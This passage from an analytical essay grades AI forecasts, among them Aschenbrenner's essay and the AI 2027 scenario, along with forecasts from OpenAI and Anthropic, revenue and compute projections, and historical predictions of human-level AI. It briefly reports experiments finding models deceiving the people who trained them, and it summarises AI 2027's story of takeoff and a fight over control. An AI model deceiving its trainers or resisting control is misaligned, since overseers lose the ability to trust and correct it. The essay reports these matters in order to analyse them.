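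Collier asked whether people with bold views on AI underestimate how slowly things move in the physical world, as the wrong forecast about chip factories suggests. Kokotajlo thinks this is a myth. He points out that he had also forecast no self-driving cars and no boost to economic growth by 2026, and that he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He is right that one wrong forecast doesn't establish a general bias, but the disagreement shows how much a grader's conclusion depends on which predictions they group together.

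### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay has more numbers than Kokotajlo's. He expected bigger training runs and better algorithms to each add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. Together they would produce a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude, each year, which is close to the rate that later data showed and nearly three times Cotra's 2020 forecast. Including gains from "unhobbling", such as teaching models to reason step by step, he projected a total increase of about five orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to 2027, which he expected to be enough for AGI. He also predicted that the US government would take over the leading AI labs by 2027 or 2028.

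*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked Aschenbrenner's essay against evidence up to May 21, 2026. Before any company had released a reasoning model, Aschenbrenner predicted that models would improve greatly by thinking longer. He also said that models would master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within one or two model generations. The best model he cited scored 60%, and by May 2026 a Gemini model had scored 94.3%. He also foresaw that electric power would limit data centers and that companies would turn to natural gas.

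The political forecasts did much worse. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the US had loosened its export controls instead of tightening them. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner's optimism about controlling AI has probably held up worst, since later experiments found models deceiving the people who trained them.

In the May version of *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), Dubach counted eight technology and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight political ones as falsified. The August version describes the political forecasts as "mostly unfulfilled or reversed" and calls this verdict provisional, because some deadlines are in 2027 or later. Some of the eight successes are also generous. One was a market forecast by the chipmaker AMD that Aschenbrenner had only cited, and AMD repeating or raising its own forecast doesn't confirm it. Another concerned AI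 chips going to the Persian Gulf, which Aschenbrenner had warned against rather than predicted.

Harris (2026) published a separate scorecard, *How did Leopold do?*, in March. Harris wrote the prompts, Anthropic's Claude did the analysis, and Google's Gemini criticized it. According to the scorecard, Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was revenue. He had predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Harris could find was $60 billion. A commenter objected that this was within a factor of two with three months left, and Harris softened the wording.

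Later figures supported the commenter. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd, so the forecast was almost exactly right if it was about the industry. If it was about a single company, it was still wrong in September, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

Under Harris's post, another commenter gave a third scorecard, with three predictions on track, two open and one wrong. The government takeover was one of the two still open. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leaders. Commenters also disagreed about the predicted race between the US and China. One saw no arms race, while another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive, which partly supports Aschenbrenner, but found little sign that the Chinese state was pushing them toward AGI.

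The scorecards broadly agree that he was right about computing power and the pace of progress. They disagree mainly on predictions that lack a clear deadline or don't specify whose revenue or which models count. Dubach concludes that scenarios with dates work well for trends that behave like laws, such as growth in computing, and badly for politics. Another explanation is that scenario writers tend to predict dramatic change everywhere. That habit would have produced the same hits and misses, because in these years technology changed dramatically and politics mostly did not.

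### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came from a more elaborate process. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments in a crisis. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. The team also published supporting forecasts, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

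The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI agents are unreliable in 2025. In 2027, AI becomes good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence around the end of that year. China steals the leading American model, and the US government builds closer ties with the companies. The authors wrote one ending in which the race continues, then a second in which development slows, because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

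The authors did not all expect this to happen by 2027. On the website they call the scenario their best guess, but according to a later note, 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Alexander wrote in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which differs from a best guess because it would mean the authors saw an 80% chance of slower progress.

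The supporting work contained a larger disagreement, about when AI would match the best programmers. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote that forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to get there as the other forecasters did. A single story can follow only one of these views, so people who read only the scenario would not have seen the other.

### The pace multiplier

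*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with actual events. For each quantity, it estimates a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress relative to progress in the scenario, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

A simple version of the multiplier divides the time a change took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. When the team published the scenario in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, so the multiplier is about 2/6, or 0.33.

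The same arithmetic converts a pace multiplier into a forecast. If real progress runs at m times the scenario's pace, an event t months into the scenario should happen after t/m months. The scenario's takeoff, the period from full automation of programming to superintelligence, begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027.

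Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on how they average. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives computing almost half the weight. They preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives computing the same weight as any other category.

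Suppose that the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight averaged 53%. The mean of all 15 would be 75%. If the other eight fell into four equal categories, the mean of the five categories would be 62%. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the ones that Lifland and Kokotajlo report:

| How they averaged | Pace | Takeoff begins, by simple division |
|---|---|---|
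| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the forecast by almost a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo have a sensible reason for preferring categories, since they worry about AI's abilities rather than the number of chips. They published the other figures too, and their preferred method makes the scenario look less accurate. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

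A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%. The full regrade in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, again depending on the method, and the team used 75% for its projections. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team left benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and computing predictions for late 2025 out of the regrade because they were old. Part of the change from 65% to 75% may come from the different set of questions. Removing the benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, would raise the average, while removing the computing predictions, which had mostly gone well, would lower it.

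### Misses in both directions

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese AI's distance behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
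| China concentrates its AI projects and chips, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the end of 2025, more than half a year behind the mid-2025 forecast. Anthropic's revenue was 71% above the forecast by September 2026, a much larger error in the other direction. AI companies differ in how they count sales through partners, but this would explain the whole gap only if partners kept more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue.

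Some of the descriptive forecasts were accurate. The authors expected that in 2025 personal assistants that could order food or book travel would struggle to find users, while coding agents would change how programmers worked. Both happened. They also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Gemini alarmed their users. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that the 2025 "MechaHitler" incident may contradict this, though users prompted some of it. They say other correct statements were easy to make because they were already true in April 2025.

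The forecast of how much AI would speed up programmers got one of the lowest grades, mostly because the team later decided it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published an experiment that found AI had slowed programmers down. In replies on the blog Second Thoughts, an author explains that a 17% figure for this item is due more to that revision than to slow improvement.

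Suppose the scenario starts with programmers working 1.3 times as fast and expects 1.6 by the end of the year, but later evidence shows that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. The real gain was 0.25, or 83% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the original starting estimate of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction. The AI Futures Project says that its method therefore "arguably" grades the scenario too harshly.

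An error in a published graph caused a similar problem with METR's time horizons. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, counting only runs that matched the scenario's speed. But the curve on the team's published graph mistakenly rose faster, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. An outside grader would probably use the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

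In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. On that estimate, it took 19 months to reach a speed-up that took 24 months in the scenario, a multiplier of about 1.26. In February, the team had graded the speed-up from AI as far behind schedule, though the November calculation uses a closely related measure that is not the same as uplift for programmers.

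### What an outside grader would change

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd made the revenue comparison for September 2026 but cites the team's own range of 70% to 90% for the overall judgment, so that judgment isn't an independent check on the range. The team published a spreadsheet of its quantitative predictions and their outcomes, so others could redo the scoring.

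An outside grader would want to settle the list of predictions and the averaging method before looking at the results. To assess the scenario's accuracy, the grader would keep expired predictions, though dropping them makes sense for a team that wants to know the current pace. The grader would also have to decide how to treat survey questions that may not measure what the authors intended. The largest error in the August regrade was in the forecast of how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The authors think AI is plainly more prominent than it was a year earlier, but the survey they had chosen showed no progress, so the forecast counts as a miss under their rule.

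Comparing the scenario with simple baselines could make its accuracy look better or worse. SWE-bench Verified stood at 72% at the time of the forecast, so predicting no change would have been off by 2.5 points in mid-2025, while the scenario was off by 10.5. On time horizons, the typical model run was almost exactly right, while the seven-month doubling time that METR published just before the scenario turned out to be too long. The team hasn't reported such a comparison for all 15 predictions, so a pace of 65% or 75% doesn't show whether the scenario did better than extending the trends of early 2025.

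Difficulty ratings like those in the review of the 2021 essay would help too, since a correct statement about something already true in April 2025 should count less than a correct forecast of revenue. But graders can disagree widely. When the reviewer of that essay had OpenAI's o3-mini grade some of the same predictions, its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which accounts for some of the difference.

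No one can yet grade the claims that made *AI 2027* famous, because the takeoff, the theft of the leading model and the fight over control are all set in 2027. The 2025 and 2026 chapters mostly extend existing trends in computing, revenue and coding, so their accuracy would be only modest evidence for the later claims. Kokotajlo told Collier in an interview that *AI 2027* should be harder to get right than the 2021 essay because it contains more technological transitions, even though it covers fewer years.

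## Forecasts and plans inside AI companies

AI companies often know, months before outside forecasters, how their unreleased models score, how many chips they have ordered and what their largest customers have agreed to pay. If this inside knowledge makes forecasts more accurate, company forecasts should be among the best.

Outsiders see only a few of AI companies' forecasts and plans. Companies publish technical reports and sometimes research goals with dates, and their revenue plans tend to reach journalists during fundraising. Spending commitments and safety thresholds also imply forecasts, though less obviously. A company that sets a safety threshold states what it will do if a model reaches some dangerous ability, but usually not when it expects that to happen. Companies have commercial reasons to keep the rest private. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released internal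 measurements in November 2026, he acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

The forecasts that outsiders see are therefore a selected sample, which can make a company look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose that half of a company's internal forecasts turn out right, and that it publishes 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 80% of its published forecasts will be right.

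### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 report

The most exact forecasts inside AI companies are about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the three values are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07.

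A scaling law says that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training:

L(C) = aC^(−k) + b

Here C is the amount of computing, b is the loss that would remain however much computing the company used, and a and k are constants. Since ln(L − b) = ln a − k ln C, plotting L − b against C on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. A company can train a series of small models, extend the line through their results, and estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found a k of about 0.05, with b equal to zero. At that value of k, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

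OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of the method. The company fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It also accurately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

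GPT-4's loss could be predicted with high accuracy, but its performance on a task called hindsight neglect could not. In this task, the model reads about someone who took a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. A person who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision even if they happen to win. Among models smaller than GPT-4, the larger ones did worse because they increasingly judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller models would have got the direction wrong.

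The loss forecast meets most of the requirements for a structured forecast, with a stated method and an indisputable outcome. But OpenAI, which made the forecast, published it only after the result was known. OpenAI wrote in the report that it planned to register predictions of its models' abilities before large training runs, which would have solved that problem.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki's November 2026 post was the next large release of this kind of data. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining only) on a fixed set of the company's code. The last column below converts each figure to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

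| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

The changes look small, and only the last row of the table is a forecast. Pachocki adds that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

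Two days later METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need five or six months to get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

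A scaling law on its own does not produce a bend like this. If computing grows by a factor of g each year and the loss L has no floor, L falls each year by about k × ln(g) × L, which shrinks as L shrinks. With k = 0.05, the old rate corresponds to effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and the new rate to a factor of about 50. The value of k comes from other text and much smaller models, and a floor would change both growth figures, so they are useful mainly for their contrast, which shows how abrupt the change was.

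One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model nicknamed Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research arriving at once. gw claims only that METR should have treated this as the default explanation, not that it is definitely true. The scaling law gives the explanation some support. With k = 0.05, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. Epoch AI estimated that the field's effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, which would be more than a thousandfold in three years, so OpenAI's pretraining was probably well behind the trend even after the jump. If so, part of the new rate is a one-time gain, much like o3's jump on FrontierMath,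 and a forecast that extends it through 2027 will be too high.

The bend may also be partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If a new scheme splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the same total loss is spread over fewer of them, and GPT-4's 0.91 would become 1.01 with no change in ability. Such a shift would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look sharper. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI scaling, suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

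Even an accurate loss forecast is of little help in predicting which tasks a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss would have expected almost no progress in 2025, but the record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% that year. The progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which pretraining loss does not capture. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that loss misses, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. On that estimate, loss accounts for about half of the progress, though Ivanov is unsure that the result applies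 to the leading closed models.

The published chart shows loss against dates, so outsiders can extend the line but can't fit a scaling law or check whether OpenAI's predictions for each model held up. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

### The research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman added that the company might totally fail to meet them. The goals had dates, which most company statements lack, but no test for deciding whether OpenAI had met them.

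On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the first goal met, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that figures accompanying the announcement showed researchers running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This ratio measures how much the company uses its agents but does not measure the quality of their work, and OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't grow as fast as such figures.

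A second OpenAI post in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured the agents' results. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. The formula for METR's time horizons gives a rough estimate for longer work. If the 46% success rate applies to three-hour tasks and β is 1, the 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours, and agents would finish about 10% of tasks that take three eight-hour days. The value of β is an assumption, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, which raises the success rate. A strict grader would still hesitate to call this an intern who can do several days of work, though the definition only requires some such tasks.

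Outside forecasts had expected much more progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, taken literally, implies a time horizon at 80% success 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally, and that the gap widened between June and October. OpenAI's own goal was modest compared with that scenario, and the company more or less reached it on time. But OpenAI set the date, assigned the staff and then defined the goal itself, so its success is hard to compare with a forecast that someone else resolved.

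The second goal is harder to meet by defining it loosely. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its March 2028 target, which is later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes in the September post that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

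### Anthropic's submission of March 2025

Anthropic made its most testable public forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface available to a human worker, reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

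The submission's window is still open, but Anthropic's chief executive has since given a later one. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is close to a year later than the date expected in the submission fifteen months earlier. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities in "domain after domain", which is still a weaker claim than the submission's.

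Mathematics is the clearest success in Anthropic's forecast. AI settled a Millennium problem in September 2026, although OpenAI's agents did it, not Anthropic's. The requirement of days or weeks of independent work looks less secure, judging by OpenAI's internal figures. A grader would also have to decide what "most disciplines" means, and whether a system that exists only inside a company counts as having emerged. If Anthropic's forecast resolves "no" in spring 2027, it will probably have missed by much less than AI researchers' median forecast of 2047 for human-level machines.

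### Revenue plans

Companies forecast revenue more often than anything else, and they have more direct control over it than over scientific results. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and $11.6 billion in 2025. Revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to the personal essay *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose*. The essay collects its figures from press reports and warns that they all come from leaks or private briefings, since OpenAI doesn't publish audited accounts.

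On those numbers, the plan was 11% too low. Revenue rose from about $1.6 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and repeating that growth rate would have given a worse forecast of $8.6 billion, which is 35% too low. But the 2023 figure is uncertain. If it was nearer $1 billion, repeating the growth rate gives $13.7 billion, which is more accurate than the company's plan.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who answered a few months after OpenAI's projection, were 47% too low on the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies. Their task was harder in some ways, since annualized revenue changes faster than a full year's total. But OpenAI also knew its own contracts and prices, which probably helps a great deal in forecasting a year ahead.

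In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualized revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2026, and up to $26 billion in its best case. By September 2026 its annualized revenue was about $65 billion, two and a half times the best case. Companies have reasons to show investors targets they expect to beat, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap is so large that Anthropic, like nearly everyone else, probably did not foresee how fast demand for coding agents would grow.

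Figures in a sales pitch should be read differently from forecasts. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic, before its stock market listing, was preparing to tell investors about a total addressable market of $30 trillion. This is the amount that customers could conceivably spend. It has no date or probability, so no outcome could show that it was wrong.

### Data centers as forecasts

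A company that signs a contract for computing power years ahead is betting that it will be able to pay. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said the company expected annual revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030. The essay on OpenAI's finances gives a gross margin of about 33% for 2025, so serving customers cost about two thirds of revenue. If the whole $1.4 trillion were spent on serving customers at the same margin, revenue would have to total roughly $2.1 trillion over the eight years. Revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 69% a year, reaching about $180 billion in 2030 and $870 billion in 2033.

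OpenAI also spends heavily on computing for research, which raises the revenue it needs, but investors and lenders can cover part of the bill for years. The commitments can change. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year instead of $175 billion.

A commitment also reveals less about the builder's beliefs than its size suggests. Suppose that a data center costs $100 and returns $300 if demand arrives, and that the owner can recover only $20 if it doesn't. Building pays on average when

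300p + 20(1 − p) > 100

which holds for any p above 29%. A company could build the data center while thinking that the demand probably won't come. Competition lowers the threshold further, because a company that builds too little may lose its place in the market, while one that builds too much may be able to lease the excess to someone else. Huge spending therefore shows that companies take rapid growth seriously, but it would be a mistake to treat the revenue needed to pay for it as their median forecast.

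### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An AI company can affect whether its own forecasts come true. It can hire people to meet a forecast, or hold back a model and miss it.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. No specific incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of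 its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic's view of how fast AI was advancing then led it to slow its own AI development.

The delay could determine whether the March 2025 forecast comes true. gw cites outside estimates that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. A run that began in mid-November would have finished between mid-February and mid-March, which is still early 2027. One that begins in January will finish in April or May, with the later stages of training still to come. Unless an existing Claude model qualifies, the delay has probably made Anthropic miss its own forecast's deadline. Someone who scores the forecast in mid-2027 may then blame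 poor foresight, although the company might have met it by carrying on as planned.

Such forecasts are hard to score because people's reactions to them can change the outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if nobody warns about it, but a company slows down more the more alarming the forecast is, so that publishing a probability q changes the actual probability to f(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance drops to 30% and the forecast looks overconfident. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct after publication, because f(0.4) = 0.4.

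Goals work the other way. If announcing a target helps to bring it about, f(q) might be 0.2 + 0.6q. A company that privately expects 20% and publishes 20% raises the chance to 32%, and one that publishes 90% raises it to 74%. A bold announcement is then partly a way of getting the result, as OpenAI's research intern target may have been. The Brier score can't separate foresight from influence, and honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to earn the best expected score, because that guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome.

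The loss record would have the same problem if it became the basis for a rule. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and warn that companies could game them. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its measured loss would presumably be high. If companies had a reason to keep measured loss high, it would no longer be a good basis for predicting what their models can do.

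If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay leaves a company's horizon about 21% shorter on any given date than it would have been, which is well within the uncertainty of a single METR measurement. If competitors don't slow down too, forecasts for the best model in the world barely change. Karpf, whose article appeared before the delay, argues that Amodei shouldn't decide the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. The announcement came 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, so it could no longer affect what the company received for its shares.

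Forecasters can protect themselves by stating a condition. In November, Lifland and colleagues limited their 2027 date to a world in which nobody deliberately slows development. They also need a rule for what counts as slowing. Anthropic says it has already deliberately slowed down by at least six weeks, and someone will have to decide whether that voids the forecast.

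## Predictions by leaders and commentators

Unlike most company goals, most public predictions about AI have no date and no team working toward them. Anyone can find a quotation that makes experts look foolish or prescient. A collection of predictions is better evidence than a single quotation, but whoever compiles it still has to decide which predictions to include and what each one meant.

### Sixty years of dates

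The best-known collection of AI predictions begins in 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, found its 257 predictions by searching the literature. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the person gave a 50% chance. If the prediction was about something slightly different, such as superintelligence, he used its date unchanged. Some phrases required judgment. For example, "within thirty years," said in 1990, becomes 2005 if read as a range and 2020 if read as an endpoint. AI Impacts (2015) cleaned the data and instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. These changes moved the median prediction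 from 2030 to 2037.

In Armstrong's coding, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The paper concluded that the experts' dates looked the same as non-experts' dates and those in 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. It also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The joke seems to be unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

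The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that the paper used recorded how each person had reached their date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. It covered experts who relied on intuition and also non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a few people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by what they worked on:

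| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but researchers who had devoted their careers to general AI clearly expected it much sooner than their colleagues did. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the paper's broader conclusion still holds, because experts disagree widely, many old predictions failed, and people rarely develop expertise without feedback.

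The cluster of predictions around 20 years ahead also holds up. If people were tracking a fixed date, a prediction made ten years later would put AI ten years closer. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they put AI, so the distance hardly changed. Most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, though, which weakens the test. Alexander suspected that AI researchers also tended to give the same distance whatever the date, since their survey answers bunched at five and ten years. Still, a 2010 forecast of AI in 20 years points to 2030, which no longer looks implausible, so some people who repeated the cliché may turn out to have been right.

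AI Impacts also compared the collection with surveys of similar people, and the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. For example, the median date was 2051 among AI researchers who made public statements and 2062 among AI researchers in one set of interviews. The decade is a rough figure, because about half of the seven comparisons showed no clear gap. The difference probably arises because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. If so, informal predictions lean toward early dates even before journalists choose which ones to print.

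### Was early AI as overhyped as people remember?

People often cite the failed AI predictions of the 1960s as a reason to discount today's predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and tracing famous quotations to their sources. He concluded that the hype about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was.

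One of Muehlhauser's examples is Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. The passage may leave less doubt than Muehlhauser suggests, since people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them.

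In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. This quotation is weaker evidence because Minsky denied having said it, and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Other predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the reigning champion. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994.

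The earliest known survey, from 1972, shows that these men were unrepresentative. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median date was therefore between 1992 and 2022, which was too early but at least 14 years after 1978.

Some contemporaries were also skeptical of the optimists. At a panel in 1961, the AI researcher John McCarthy urged John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic about computers. Pierce, who was not an expert on them, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky later offered some optimistic bets, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, and would probably have sided with Pierce after more than 40. He acknowledges that he can't know this, because he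 read the arguments knowing how the next 50 years went.

The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The collection is also a poor sample of opinion, so the saying that "AI has always been 20 years away" fairly describes only what a few outspoken people said. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

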